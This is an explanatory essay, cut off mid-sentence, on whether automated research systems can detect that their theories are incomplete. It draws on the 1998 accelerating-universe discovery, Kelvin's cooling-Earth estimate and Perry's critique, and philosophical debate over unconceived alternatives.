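# Can automated research systems recognize that their best theories are incomplete?

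## What it means for a research system to know that a theory is incomplete

A scientific theory is incomplete when it leaves out something that affects the observations it covers. In a well-documented case from 1998, two teams of astronomers trying to measure how quickly the expansion of the universe was slowing found that it was speeding up. Both teams observed Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose true brightness astronomers know well enough to estimate their distance from how faint they look. The redshift of a supernova's light, or how much its wavelengths have stretched on the way, shows how much the universe has grown since the explosion. Together, the distances and redshifts show how the expansion has changed over time. Astronomers had expected it to slow because matter attracts matter.

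At first, one team's computer programs allowed for no force except the gravity of matter. In the fall of 1997, as Adam Riess recalls in *My Path to the Accelerating Universe*, the programs returned a universe dominated by negative mass, which does not exist. Riess then added, "in desperation", the cosmological constant, a term for a repulsive energy of empty space that Einstein had introduced long before, and the fit made sense. Such results are usually mistakes, so Riess spent a long time looking for an error.

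In *Observational Evidence from Supernovae for an Accelerating Universe and a Cosmological Constant*, Riess, Filippenko and colleagues (1998) reported that distant supernovae were on average 10 to 15% farther away than they would be in a low-density universe without a cosmological constant. When the team set the constant to zero, one of its two methods gave a matter density of −0.38 ± 0.22, on a scale where 1 is the density at which matter alone makes space flat. The team also estimated how much dust, selection bias, gravitational lensing and changes in supernovae over cosmic time could distort the distances, and none of these removed the effect. The team's leader, Brian Schmidt, told Glanz (1998) that his reaction was "somewhere between amazement and horror", with horror because most astronomers would probably not believe the result. The rival team, Perlmutter, Aldering and colleagues (1999),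 reached the same conclusion in *Measurements of Ω and Λ from 42 High-Redshift Supernovae* and put the probability of a positive constant at 99%.

The program gave no warning in 1997. It returned the best value available under its assumptions, and it took someone who knew that mass cannot be negative to recognize that value as a failure. A better theory, which included the cosmological constant, already existed. Perlmutter's team had worked out by 1995 how to separate the effect of matter from that of the constant, and its first seven supernovae had, with large uncertainty, suggested a universe without the constant. Whether software could do as well, or could manage when no better theory exists yet, depends on how it does research.

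### The research loop

An automated research system is software that proposes hypotheses, runs or orders experiments, interprets the results and decides what to do next, with little human direction. Its work falls into five steps, which the supernova story can illustrate:

1. It proposes theories, such as a universe that contains only matter.
2. It chooses an experiment or observation, for example how distant the next supernovae should be.
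3. It runs the experiment, or orders it from a laboratory or a telescope.
4. It updates its assessment of the theories, often by giving each a posterior probability, the probability that a theory has once the evidence is in.
5. It stops, or goes round again.

The system can miss an omission at any of these points. All the proposals may share it, or the experiments may cover only conditions where it makes no difference. The update may only rank the theories against one another, or the system may stop one experiment too early.

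By late 2026, software had performed each step of the research loop in at least one setting, but it seldom completed the whole loop reliably. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a laboratory built around a robot called Eve studies brewer's yeast. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes how this laboratory identifies biological questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the results with minimal human intervention. A review, *The AI scientist arrives* (Ying, 2026), reports that another system, The AI Scientist, goes from a hypothesis to a peer-reviewed manuscript. The review also lists silent errors and reproducibility failures among the persistent faults of such systems. Robotic laboratories run day and night, but graduate students still repair them, as *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*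 (Sisson, 2026) reports. In biomedicine, several systems have produced findings that laboratories then confirmed, but *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) calls the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

People also still decide much of what happens before the loop starts. *Artificial intelligence for science* (Battleday and Gershman, 2024) separated solving a well-posed problem from posing it, which means deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and what constraints it must satisfy. For most systems of that time, researchers had settled both in advance. Systems such as Eve now pick their own questions within a field, but the range of possible answers has widened less. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) observes that most closed-loop systems are still built on the assumption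 that their current stock of theories is rich enough.

### Hypothesis spaces and what lies outside them

That stock is the system's hypothesis space, all the theories it can express and consider. Battleday and Gershman give the example of STAHLp, a program that "discovers" oxygen when its users enter two beliefs about mercury, one of which involves phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought metals gave off when heated. The two beliefs lead to a contradiction, which the program resolves by adding oxygen to one of them. But its makers had already listed oxygen as a possible ingredient of a substance. Most continental chemists before Lavoisier would not have allowed that, because they did not think that air entered into chemical combinations. Lavoisier had to enlarge the hypothesis space before he could reach the same result, whereas STAHLp started with the enlarged one.

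A model is misspecified when the process that really produced the data lies outside it. Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, a review of the problem in physics, write this as

$$P^\star \notin \{P_\theta : \theta \in \Theta\}$$

where $P^\star$ is the real process, $P_\theta$ is the model with its parameters set to $\theta$, and $\Theta$ contains every value the parameters may take. In the matter-only model of the universe, $\theta$ is the density of matter, and no physically possible density makes the expansion accelerate. A whole hypothesis space is misspecified when this holds for every model in it. The definition is deliberately strict, since $P^\star$ includes hidden variables and causes as well as the observable results. A model that produces all the right observations through the wrong mechanism is therefore still misspecified, and no test against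 those observations will reveal it.

Taken literally, this makes nearly every working model misspecified, and physicists know it, since they cut off infinite series and use instruments of limited resolution. Errors of this kind are known unknowns, because someone has identified the source and can allow for it with a wider margin of error. An unknown unknown is a source of error that nobody has identified, so the margin doesn't account for it. A known unknown can also hide an unknown one. Cosmologists estimate the distances of many galaxies from their colours, after calibrating the method on a smaller sample with precise distances. They know the estimates are rough, but if the smaller sample contains too many bright, nearby galaxies, they will also misjudge how rough the estimates are, and may not realize it. A research system that lists its uncertainties has shown only that it can handle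 known unknowns.

The usual sign that a theory is missing something is an anomaly, an observation that should not occur under the theory, or should occur at a different rate. A rare event is not an anomaly if the theory predicts its rarity. Detectors seldom register mergers of two black holes, but they do so about as often as theory predicts, which supports the theory. An anomaly can also have a cause outside the theory, so finding a discrepancy and tracing its source are separate tasks. In 2011, faulty equipment in the OPERA experiment's timing system made neutrinos appear to travel faster than light.

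Premature closure means treating a question as settled while a serious alternative remains untested or unconceived. Perlmutter's team would have done this if they had declared the matter closed after seven supernovae. It can also happen without such a declaration, when nobody raises the question at all. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, warn of systematic blind spots, regions that artificial scientists leave unexplored because of hidden biases in their design or badly chosen objectives.

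### Three abilities that are easy to confuse

Software can be said to know that a theory is incomplete only if its behaviour shows it. The system might report a failure, add a new kind of theory, place less than full confidence in its existing theories or keep experimenting. People tend to conflate three abilities when they talk about this kind of knowledge, though the abilities differ considerably in difficulty.

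Noticing that one theory fails is the easiest part. The matter-only model of the universe gave an impossible density, while a model with one more term gave a possible one. A program with both models could have compared them itself, as ordinary statistical software routinely does.

It is harder to notice that every theory on the list fails, because comparing the candidates no longer helps. If a program had compared ten models of the universe with different densities of matter but no cosmological constant, one would still have fitted best and ranked first. Ma and colleagues point out that the candidates can even come to agree with one another while all of them are wrong, because they share the omission. The system needs a way to test the whole list against the data, and statisticians have several. Ma and colleagues built one into a discovery system and tried it on 200 simulated environments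 whose true mechanism they had kept out of the system's vocabulary. The system reported that its library of mechanisms was insufficient in 88% of cases and endorsed a wrong model in 5.5%. So software can have this ability, at least in small artificial worlds whose designers know the answer. But rejecting the list, which is what the 88% measures, falls far short of supplying the missing mechanism.

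The last ability is to suspect that an equally good theory exists when no data yet favour it. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues give an example from physics. Hendrik Lorentz's equations for how measurements of space and time change with motion began as an ad hoc device to accommodate electromagnetic experiments. Einstein later derived them from simple principles, notably that the speed of light is the same for every observer. Both accounts predict the same observations, but only Einstein's extended easily to situations its author had not considered. A system holding Lorentz's version would have found no anomaly in those experiments and would have passed any test of fit, so it would have needed some other reason to look further. That reason might be the history of science, in which accepted theories have been replaced by ones nobody had thought of. It might also be what Cruz-Martinez and colleagues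 call taste, a sense of which adequate explanation is likely to generalize. They think current discovery systems built on language models lack taste, but they offer this as a judgement in a part of their review they describe as speculative, and they report no experiment on it.

This kind of suspicion is also hard to score. A system could safely attach the same warning to every conclusion, but the warning would carry no information. A useful warning must be stronger in some fields than in others, and it must change what the system does next. Success at rejecting a bad list doesn't show whether a system has this suspicion, because the Lorentz case contains nothing to reject.

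### Why a proof can be certified and a theory cannot

Mathematical proofs can be verified in a way that empirical theories cannot. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds: the hypothesis is stated correctly in Lean, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and several independent checking programs accept the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that all 175,187 modules compile and that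 the main theorems rest on only three standard axioms.

The certificate is possible because a formal proof is finite and states all its assumptions. A machine can check every step, so it can find any gap, meaning a step that does not follow from earlier ones, without anyone having to understand the argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a full check without errors, although the accompanying readable guide was still a 265-page draft in late November and rested on thirteen hypotheses that it does not itself prove outright. Human judgement was needed only to decide whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that statement.

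For an empirical theory, the corresponding question is whether the theory matches the world, whose assumptions are not written down anywhere. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues state that no diagnostic can confirm that a model is correctly specified. Part of the difficulty is practical. Zitnik contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate takes almost no effort, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The rest of the difficulty would remain even if experiments were free and instant. After 1998, astronomers found a good way to tell an accelerating universe from one in which dust or some other effect dims distant supernovae. Such dimming should continue at still greater distances, whereas an expansion that slowed before it sped up would make the most distant supernovae look relatively bright. Hubble Space Telescope observations showed that they do. Even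 so, Riess concedes that some poorly understood source of dimming could be tuned to imitate both the slowing and the speeding up exactly. Astronomers set that possibility aside because it is contrived, which is a reasonable ground but does not prove it false.

(Gödel's incompleteness theorems are a different matter: they concern statements that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, whereas an incomplete theory in the present sense leaves out part of the world.)

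The contrast matters most for the last step of the loop. A system looking for a proof can stop when the checker accepts one, but a system studying yeast or supernovae never gets that confirmation and has to stop on weaker grounds, such as running out of budget or a probability passing some threshold. That probability may have been computed over a list of theories that doesn't include the true one.

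## What the history of science shows about theories nobody had thought of

Past scientists also chose among theories that did not include the right one. Historians can see what was missing because later scientists supplied it, and in one case they can also see how the omission affected an estimate. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Earth's surface had solidified about 100 million years ago, with a possible range of 20 to 400 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so even the top of his range was too low by a factor of about eleven.

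### Kelvin's calculation

Rock gets warmer with depth, which means that the Earth is losing heat. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, Thomson used this heat loss to estimate the planet's age. He assumed that the Earth began as solid rock at one high temperature throughout, and that its surface then cooled quickly and stayed cool. At first, only a thin outer layer would have cooled, so the temperature would rise steeply with depth just below the surface. As the cooled layer thickened, the rise would become more gradual. If heat can leave the interior only by conduction, passing from hot rock to the cooler rock next to it, the steepness of the rise today shows how long the Earth has been cooling.

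The French mathematician Joseph Fourier had published the necessary mathematics in 1822. After a time $t$, the temperature gradient at the surface is

$$G = \frac{\Delta T}{\sqrt{\pi \kappa t}}$$

where $\Delta T$ is the difference between the starting temperature and the surface temperature, and $\kappa$ is the thermal diffusivity, a measure of how quickly warmth spreads through the rock. Solving for the time gives

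$$t = \frac{\Delta T^2}{\pi \kappa G^2}$$

Kelvin took 7,000°F, roughly the melting point that people then assumed for rock, as $\Delta T$. For $G$ he used the commonly accepted average of 1°F for every 50 feet of depth, and for $\kappa$ a value of 400 square feet a year, typical of rock he had studied near Edinburgh. Then

$$t = \frac{7000^2}{\pi \times 400 \times (1/50)^2} \approx 97.5 \text{ million years}$$

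which, with slightly different rounding, is the 98 million years that *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* gives.

Kelvin's range of 20 to 400 million years came from doubts about these inputs. The Edinburgh rocks conducted heat so differently that the choice of rock could cut the answer nearly in half or raise it by more than half. Measured temperature gradients ranged from 1°F in 15 feet to 1°F in 110 feet. A melting point of 10,000°F, which Kelvin thought extremely high, would have doubled the age to 200 million years. He also admitted that physicists were "very ignorant" of how heat alters the properties of rock. Kelvin knew about all of these uncertainties and made a reasonable allowance for them.

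With Kelvin's other two values unchanged, his formula gives the Earth's actual age of 4.5 billion years only if the rock started at about 47,600°F, nearly five times as hot as the surface of the Sun. Better measurements would not have helped, since the same calculation with the best modern values still gives only 24 to 96 million years, according to American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007). The error was his assumption that heat moves through the Earth only by conduction. No symbol in the formula represents that assumption, so Kelvin could not put a margin of error on it.

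Kelvin considered every other explanation of underground heat he could think of, and dismissed each one. The mathematician Siméon Poisson had suggested that the solar system once passed through a hotter region of space, but a region hot enough to leave so much heat behind would have killed everything on Earth. Kelvin thought slow chemical burning deep underground was extremely improbable, although he would not call it impossible. That left the explanation he preferred "in the present state of science", that the Earth was a warm, chemically inert body that was cooling.

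Other evidence seemed to confirm the result. Kelvin calculated that the Sun, if powered by the energy released when gravity pulled its matter together, had probably been shining for less than 100 million years. The geologist Archibald Geikie (1902) judged from the rocks that life had begun not much less than 100 million years ago. In 1893 the American geologist Clarence King wrote that the agreement between the ages of the Sun and the Earth strengthened the physicists' case. The agreement deserved less weight than he gave it, because different omissions had made both ages wrong. The Sun's age was calculated without nuclear fusion, which nobody then knew about, and the Earth's age omitted something about how heat moves.

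Better data then made the estimates less accurate. Carl Barus found in the laboratory that a typical volcanic rock is thoroughly liquid at about 1,200°C, less than a third of the 3,871°C (7,000°F) that Kelvin had used. Since Kelvin's calculated age depends on the square of the temperature, this correction alone cut 100 million years to under 10 million. King allowed for the effect of pressure on melting and settled on 24 million. By 1897 Kelvin, in *The Age of the Earth as an Abode Fitted for Life*, had narrowed his own range to between 20 and 40 million years, and "probably much nearer 20 than 40". Over 35 years, a series of sound corrections had moved the top of the range from eleven times too low to more than a hundred times too low.

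Kelvin (William Thomson) wrote in *On the Sun's Heat* that people cannot count on the Sun's warmth for many million years more, "unless sources now unknown to us" exist. Such a source did exist, and Kragh (2016) calls the theory of it that Hans Bethe published in 1939 a watershed in solar physics. But Kelvin's reservation was about the Sun's future, and it did not change any of his figures. He repeated it in 1897, in the lecture where he cut his estimate of the Earth's age to 20 to 40 million years.

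### Perry's objection

In 1894, John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the flaw in Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. He tried to persuade Kelvin privately, failed, and published his objection in *Nature* in 1895. Kelvin was unlikely to have made a mathematical mistake, so Perry proposed to examine the assumptions. If heat moves much more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface, the deep interior can keep supplying heat to the crust, and the temperature gradient near the surface stays steep for far longer. A fluid or partly fluid interior would do this by convection, as hot material rises and cool material sinks. Perry found that if a solid lid 50 kilometres thick covered a perfectly stirred interior, the measured gradients were compatible with any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

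A simplified version of the calculation shows why the change is so large. In a lid of thickness $L$ the gradient is the temperature difference across it divided by $L$, so it falls only as fast as the whole interior cools. The time it takes to fall to the present value $G$ is

$$t = \frac{RL}{3\kappa}\,\ln\frac{\Delta T}{LG}$$

where $R$ is the Earth's radius. With a 50-kilometre lid and Kelvin's own values for everything else, this comes to about 2.2 billion years, more than twenty times his result from the same measurements.

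Kelvin's reply, reprinted in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, addressed Perry's narrower suggestion that hot rock might conduct heat better than cold rock. Kelvin cited experiments on five kinds of rock in which conductivity either hardly changed or fell as temperature rose, and he moved his estimate towards King's 24 million years. This was a fair answer about conductivity, but it did not address convection.

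Kelvin had a seemingly good reason to ignore convection. The tides that the Moon raises in the solid Earth had convinced him that the planet is as rigid as steel, and he took this to rule out a fluid interior. Perry answered that rock might be rigid for hours and still flow over a billion years, and he compared it to the wax in one of Kelvin's own demonstrations. To illustrate the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light, Kelvin liked to put corks under a layer of shoemaker's wax and bullets on top. Within a year the corks had risen through the apparently solid wax and the bullets had sunk. According to American Scientist, Kelvin missed the point, and apparently so did everyone else. Yet the argument had spread far enough to appear in a New Zealand newspaper by July 1895, in the Tuapeka Times' *Geological Time*.

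Kelvin's main error in estimating the Earth's age was to neglect every means of heat transport except conduction, according to the geophysicist David Stevenson (2010) in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*. Many people still blame his ignorance of radioactivity, which Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde showed in 1903 to release heat. Ernest Rutherford encouraged this explanation in 1904, when he noticed Kelvin in the audience at one of his lectures and tactfully credited him with having limited the Earth's age only "provided no new source of heat was discovered". England, Molnar and Richter, in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth*, call the explanation incorrect. Radioactive decay produces about half of the heat that now leaves the Earth, but it is spread through a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick, and in 100 million years conduction can draw heat only from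 the outermost 100 kilometres or so. Adding radioactivity to Kelvin's model would therefore hardly have changed his answer. Physicists learned from the dating of rocks that Kelvin's estimate was wrong, but many of them misidentified the omission that caused the error.

Other physicists shared Kelvin's confidence. In 1894 the American physicist Albert Michelson told an audience in Chicago that most of the great underlying principles of physics had probably been found, and that progress would now come mainly from applying them more precisely. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896. Quantum theory and relativity followed within about a decade.

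### Three theories of heredity

Two anecdotes about physicists cannot show how common such omissions are. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that they are normal in fundamental science. His main evidence is three successive nineteenth-century theories about why children resemble their parents.

Charles Darwin proposed in 1868 that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which he called gemmules. In his theory, gemmules gather in the reproductive organs and later grow into the matching parts of the offspring, so a parent's hand helps to form the child's hand. Darwin did not consider that the two hands might have a common cause, with both developing from hereditary material that is passed down through the family and that neither hand produced.

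His cousin Francis Galton did think of this. He transfused blood between rabbits of different colours to see whether gemmules in the blood would alter their young, and found no effect. In 1875 he proposed that a fertilized egg contains a stock of hereditary elements, the stirp. A few develop into the body and are mostly used up, while the rest remain dormant and pass to the next generation. But Galton thought each element produced one particular feature. He did not consider that an element's effect might depend on which others were present, or that the same element could help build a body and also pass to the children without being used up.

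In the 1880s and 1890s, the German biologist August Weismann distinguished the hereditary material from the rest of the body more sharply than his predecessors had. To explain how one egg gives rise to muscle, nerve and skin, he supposed that the embryo divides this material as its cells multiply, until a muscle cell has only the instructions for muscle. Biologists now believe that nearly every cell keeps the full set of instructions and uses only part of it, a possibility Weismann did not consider.

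Galton had already corrected Darwin's omission, but the later omissions lasted until the twentieth century. No experiment ruled out the missing option in any of these cases, because nobody had proposed it. This history may not prove much about science as a whole, since it covers three men who worked on one problem, and their theories explained a good deal but predicted little. Stanford credits Weismann with predicting that reproductive cells receive only half of the parent cell's hereditary material, but the embryologist Edouard van Beneden had already described that halving.

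### Stanford's argument and the older one

Stanford argues against scientific realism, the view that our best theories are approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe directly. The classic historical argument against realism is the pessimistic induction. *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record* (P. D. Magnus, 2009) sets out this version of it: successful theories of the past typically turned out to be false, so ours probably will too, and we should not believe them.

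Magnus puts Stanford's argument, the "new induction", into the same form:

1. Past scientists typically failed to conceive of alternatives to the successful theories they favoured.
2. So present scientists also fail to conceive of alternatives to theirs.
3. Therefore we should not believe our best theories insofar as they rest on eliminative inference.

In an eliminative inference, someone lists the possible explanations, rules out all but one and accepts the one that is left. Detectives do this when only five people were in the house and four have alibis. Stanford objects to this reasoning only where nobody can be sure that the list is complete, as with theories of matter, the remote past or the distant universe. Greg Frost-Arnold points out in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* that general relativity, for instance, fits all the observations Isaac Newton had,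 but nobody conceived of it until the twentieth century.

The older argument, the pessimistic induction, uses a sample of theories, while Stanford's uses a sample of scientists. Magnus considers Stanford's approach an improvement because nobody knows how to count the theories that physicists held between 1800 and 1850, but there is some fact about how many physicists there were. If the pessimistic induction works, it counts against every present theory, whereas Stanford's argument counts only against those that scientists reached by elimination from a list they had no good reason to think complete.

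The two arguments also call for different replies. A realist can answer the pessimistic induction by pointing to the many important discoveries that have never been overturned. To answer Stanford, the realist would need to point to fields in which nobody had thought of any new options to consider. Insisting that present theories are better than past ones does not answer him unless present scientists are also better at thinking of every serious alternative.

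Magnus accepts only a limited version of the argument. An unconceived theory gives reason to doubt the accepted one only if the evidence of the time supports both about equally. Being compatible with the evidence is not enough. In 1785 every object that physicists had measured moved so slowly that the effects of special relativity were negligible. If someone had written down Einstein's formulas then, physicists could reasonably have set them aside as speculation, because no evidence yet favoured them. If scientists had to take seriously everything that a later discovery might make plausible, they would also have to worry that they live in a computer simulation. Magnus concludes that the argument must be justified case by case. For example, he doubts that it applies to the claim that gravity bends starlight. Astronomers have confirmed this claim for the Sun by observing eclipses, and they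 extend it to other stars because the Sun is a typical star.

### Replies

Anjan Chakravartty (2007) gives the most developed reply in *What you don't know can't hurt you*. He thinks it obvious that scientists miss alternatives their successors adopt, but denies that this matters much. The important questions, he argues, are whether some parts of a theory are likely to survive when the rest changes, and whether anyone can tell in advance which parts. He proposes trusting the parts that describe properties scientists know in enough causal detail to manipulate systematically. Physicists have held very different theories of the electron since J. J. Thomson, but all these theories gave it a negative charge, which experimenters could use. Physicists likewise kept Augustin Fresnel's equations for reflected and refracted light after abandoning the ether he believed in. Chakravartty also argues that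 belief should come in degrees. He notes that nobody in the nineteenth century could manipulate the supposed particles of heredity, so a careful realist would never have had much confidence in Darwin's, Galton's or Weismann's account of them.

Stanford objects that earlier replies of this kind work only in hindsight, because people identify the parts of an old theory that deserved belief by checking which parts they still believe. Chakravartty's test can be applied beforehand, and it does fairly well on Kelvin's case. Physicists could heat a piece of rock and measure how it conducts, and Fourier's equation is still in use. Geophysicists apply it to the ocean floor, where Kelvin's model of a cooling slab explains the depth of most of the seabed. But nobody could experiment on rock a thousand kilometres down, so someone applying the test would have trusted the law of conduction and rightly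 doubted Kelvin's account of the interior. The test would not have led them to convection or to a better estimate of the Earth's age.

Michael Devitt (2009), in *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?*, calls Stanford's version the most powerful challenge to realism but thinks realists can meet it. His defence of realism against the older argument relies on progress in method. He argues that scientists have better instruments and techniques than they had in 1860 and have learned a great deal about how to investigate things they cannot see, so they should expect to fail less often than their predecessors did.

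This is partly right, because new instruments produce observations that force new ideas on people. Before 1911, physicists assumed that the electrical resistance of metals falls smoothly as they cool. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes then cooled mercury far enough to find that its resistance vanishes, which began the study of superconductivity. But measuring better is not the same as imagining better theories. Barus's furnace improved one of the inputs to Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, yet the estimate moved further from the truth. In a related argument, Peter Lipton compared the progress of science to natural selection. Magnus replies that selection can pick only from the variants that have arisen, just as scientists can choose only among theories that someone has imagined. Stanford thinks the way modern science is organized has made it less likely to produce unorthodox theories.

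In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019), Samuel Ruhmkorff repeats his view that history gives no evidence of plausible unconceived alternatives in any particular domain of science. This is a strong point, because an induction needs cases that resemble the one in question. That biologists missed alternative theories of heredity in 1870 is poor evidence that chemists are missing alternative theories of the structure of water today. Magnus, though he defends Stanford, agrees that the cases are too varied to support a general rate. Even if scientists had missed a plausible alternative in 90% of the historical episodes studied, it would not follow that there is a 90% chance they missed one in the next.

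Ruhmkorff does not conclude that present theories are safe. He thinks the main challenge for realists is to provide evidence that there are probably no such alternatives, and he allows only that the long run of science may supply it. A scientist in a given field therefore has no historical evidence either way. This is the most damaging of the replies for anyone who hoped to tell a research system how often the true theory is missing from the list, because the historical record can't be used to estimate that frequency for a particular field.

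Frost-Arnold is willing to grant that history counts against realism, but objects that Stanford leaves out much of the best evidence. Often someone had already thought of the theory that later won, and the experts had rejected it. In the second century, Ptolemy considered whether the Earth might rotate or travel through space. He argued against both, partly because the stars show no visible shift that a moving Earth should cause. Several leading seventeenth-century scientists held that heat is the motion of small particles, and Daniel Bernoulli had something close to the modern theory of gases in 1738. Most researchers still treated heat as a substance until about 1840. One of their better reasons was that heat crosses a vacuum, where there are no particles to move.

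Kelvin belongs at least partly in this group. He knew that liquids convect, and in an 1865 paper he listed "internal fluidity" among the hypotheses that could not help geologists who wanted the Earth to have stayed much the same for 20 billion years. Before Perry, neither he nor anyone else seems to have considered that rock could be solid by every available test and still flow. That idea was in print after 1895. The missing theory was therefore an unconceived alternative for the first three decades, but over the next ten years people read it and failed to take it up.

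Chakravartty calls Stanford's new induction a "red herring", since any good answer to the pessimistic induction would answer it as well. Magnus replies that some good answers to the pessimistic induction, such as listing discoveries nobody has overturned, do not answer the new one. Magnus adds that Stanford's argument explains why successful theories have tended to fail, while the pessimistic induction is only a generalization from those failures. They are what one would expect if scientists typically cannot survey all the serious options. Magnus gives two reasons to believe that scientists cannot, neither of which depends on counting historical cases. One concerns human minds and the other concerns how research works, a distinction that matters when the researcher is a machine.

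### Whether the argument applies to machines

As it stands, the new induction does not apply to software. Its first premise is a generalization about human scientists, and a sample of nineteenth-century naturalists is no evidence about a computer program. Magnus regards generalizing about scientists as a statistical strength, but here it is a weakness. The pessimistic induction has less trouble because it generalizes about theories, regardless of who proposed them. Extending Stanford's conclusion to automated research systems requires showing that whatever made people miss alternatives also operates in machines.

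Stanford attributes missed theories to the human mind, writing that "our cognitive constitutions or faculties are not well-suited" to exhausting the possibilities from which fundamental theories come. Magnus adds that people can consider a handful of possibilities at most. If that limit were the only cause, machines would largely escape the problem, because a computer can hold millions of possibilities and compare each with the data.

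Kelvin, by contrast, had room for a further hypothesis and discussed several, but they all assumed that a rigid Earth cannot flow. A program limited to the conduction equation could have tried a billion combinations of temperature, gradient and diffusivity, and it would only have refined his estimate of "20 to 400 million years". Weismann could likewise have invented a hundred ways to distribute hereditary material among the cells without asking whether it gets distributed at all. Extra candidates help only if some of them drop the assumption that the others share. Stanford describes the spaces of possible theories as having "amorphous and indefinite contours", and a program cannot work through a set that nobody has defined.

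Unlike systems that start from a fixed list of equations, language models learn from what people have written, and the scientific literature doesn't contain possibilities that no scientist conceived of. If a model proposes only what its training text makes likely, it will tend to miss the same possibilities that scientists missed. Stanford's sample of human scientists would then be relevant again, because the model's options come from theirs. This is a reason to expect language models to have the same problem, but it doesn't establish that they will. Researchers can test this with models trained only on old texts.

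There is also a reason to expect machines to do better than the people they learn from, which is that they can combine ideas from separate fields. Physicists already knew the parts of Perry's idea, which was absent from geology. Everyone in Kelvin's circle knew that wax can be hard today and flow over a year, and they knew about convection in liquids. But before Perry nobody had applied this knowledge to the interior of a planet, and specialists in either subject had no particular reason to do so. A system that has read both literatures could in principle make many such connections with little effort. That would reduce the number of unconceived alternatives that are new combinations of existing ideas. It would help less with those that need a concept nobody has yet formed. Galton's and Weismann's omissions may have been of this sort, since nobody then had a working example of a molecule that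 carries instructions and is not used up when they are read.

Magnus's other reason applies to machines almost unchanged. Following the historian Thomas Kuhn, he argues that research advances because a community accepts a framework and works out its details without questioning all of it at once. He thinks waiting until someone had surveyed every possibility would be counterproductive, even if it could be done. This is because experiments take time and money, regardless of how much anyone can remember, so a machine with a budget also has to accept some assumptions in order to test others. Faster reasoning lets it question more assumptions, but it cannot question them all and still finish an experiment.

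A machine that could list every possible theory would still face the difficulty that Frost-Arnold describes, because it would have to use the background knowledge of its time to decide which ones to take seriously. In 1785 it would have been right to conclude that nothing supported the formulas of relativity. In 1862 a complete list would have included the theory that the solid Earth slowly flows, but the obvious test would have been the tides, which show an Earth as stiff as steel.

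## Where automated systems get their theories from

No research system works from a complete list of possible theories. Some systems build formulas from a fixed set of parts. Others ask a language model, which has learned from text what people tend to write, to suggest ideas. For both kinds of system, producing a missing theory and noticing that one is missing are separate abilities, and both matter. Astronomers, for example, knew for more than fifty years that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory of gravity, but many blamed an unseen planet, and nobody had a better theory until Einstein's in 1915. Conversely, a program can print the right theory among thousands of wrong ones without marking it.

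### Building formulas from fixed parts

The older method is symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a table of measurements. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) traces it from the early program BACON to AI Feynman, which recovered equations found in Richard Feynman's physics lectures.

BACON looks for a combination of quantities that stays constant, and stops when it finds one. If two quantities rise together, it tries their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it tries their product. Let $D$ be a planet's distance from the Sun and $P$ the time it takes to go round. Both grow from Mercury outwards, so the program tries $D/P$, which shrinks. It then multiplies that by $D$ to get $D^2/P$, which grows. The product of these two is $D^3/P^2$, which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law of planetary motion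 states. In units of the Earth's distance and year, Mars gives $1.524^3/1.881^2 \approx 1.00$.

SINDy, a later system, looks for equations that describe change over time:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \xi_1 f_1(x) + \xi_2 f_2(x) + \dots + \xi_n f_n(x)$$

Here $x$ is the measured quantity, and the user supplies the candidate terms $f_1$ to $f_n$, such as $x$, $x^2$ or $\sin x$. The program looks for coefficients $\xi$ that fit the data, with as many as possible equal to zero.

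Neither program can use a term that is missing from its list or a quantity that nobody measured. BACON could reach Kepler's law but not Newton's explanation of it, because the table has no column for force or for the mass of the Sun. Kelvin similarly had no measurements of how fast rock moves, which convection depends on. Designers cannot put every term on the list, because each one they add multiplies the number of possible formulas. Some systems, including the one Ma and colleagues built, can revise their own list, but only through the kinds of edit their designers allow.

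Formula search gives some warning when a theory is missing. If every formula on its list leaves a large error, the program can report that none of them works. The warning disappears once a formula fits. Kepler's law fits the planets almost perfectly, so a program that found it would have had no large error to indicate that it lacked a theory of gravity.

### Drawing proposals from a language model

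A language model can write any sentence, so a correct theory is always among its possible outputs. What matters is how likely the model is to write it. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, derived a limit on this from a method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a naturalist catches many species only once, there are probably many others that never turned up. Likewise, if many facts occur only once in the training text, there are probably many true statements that it does not contain. A well-calibrated model gives unseen statements a corresponding share of its output. For a large training set, the limit is roughly

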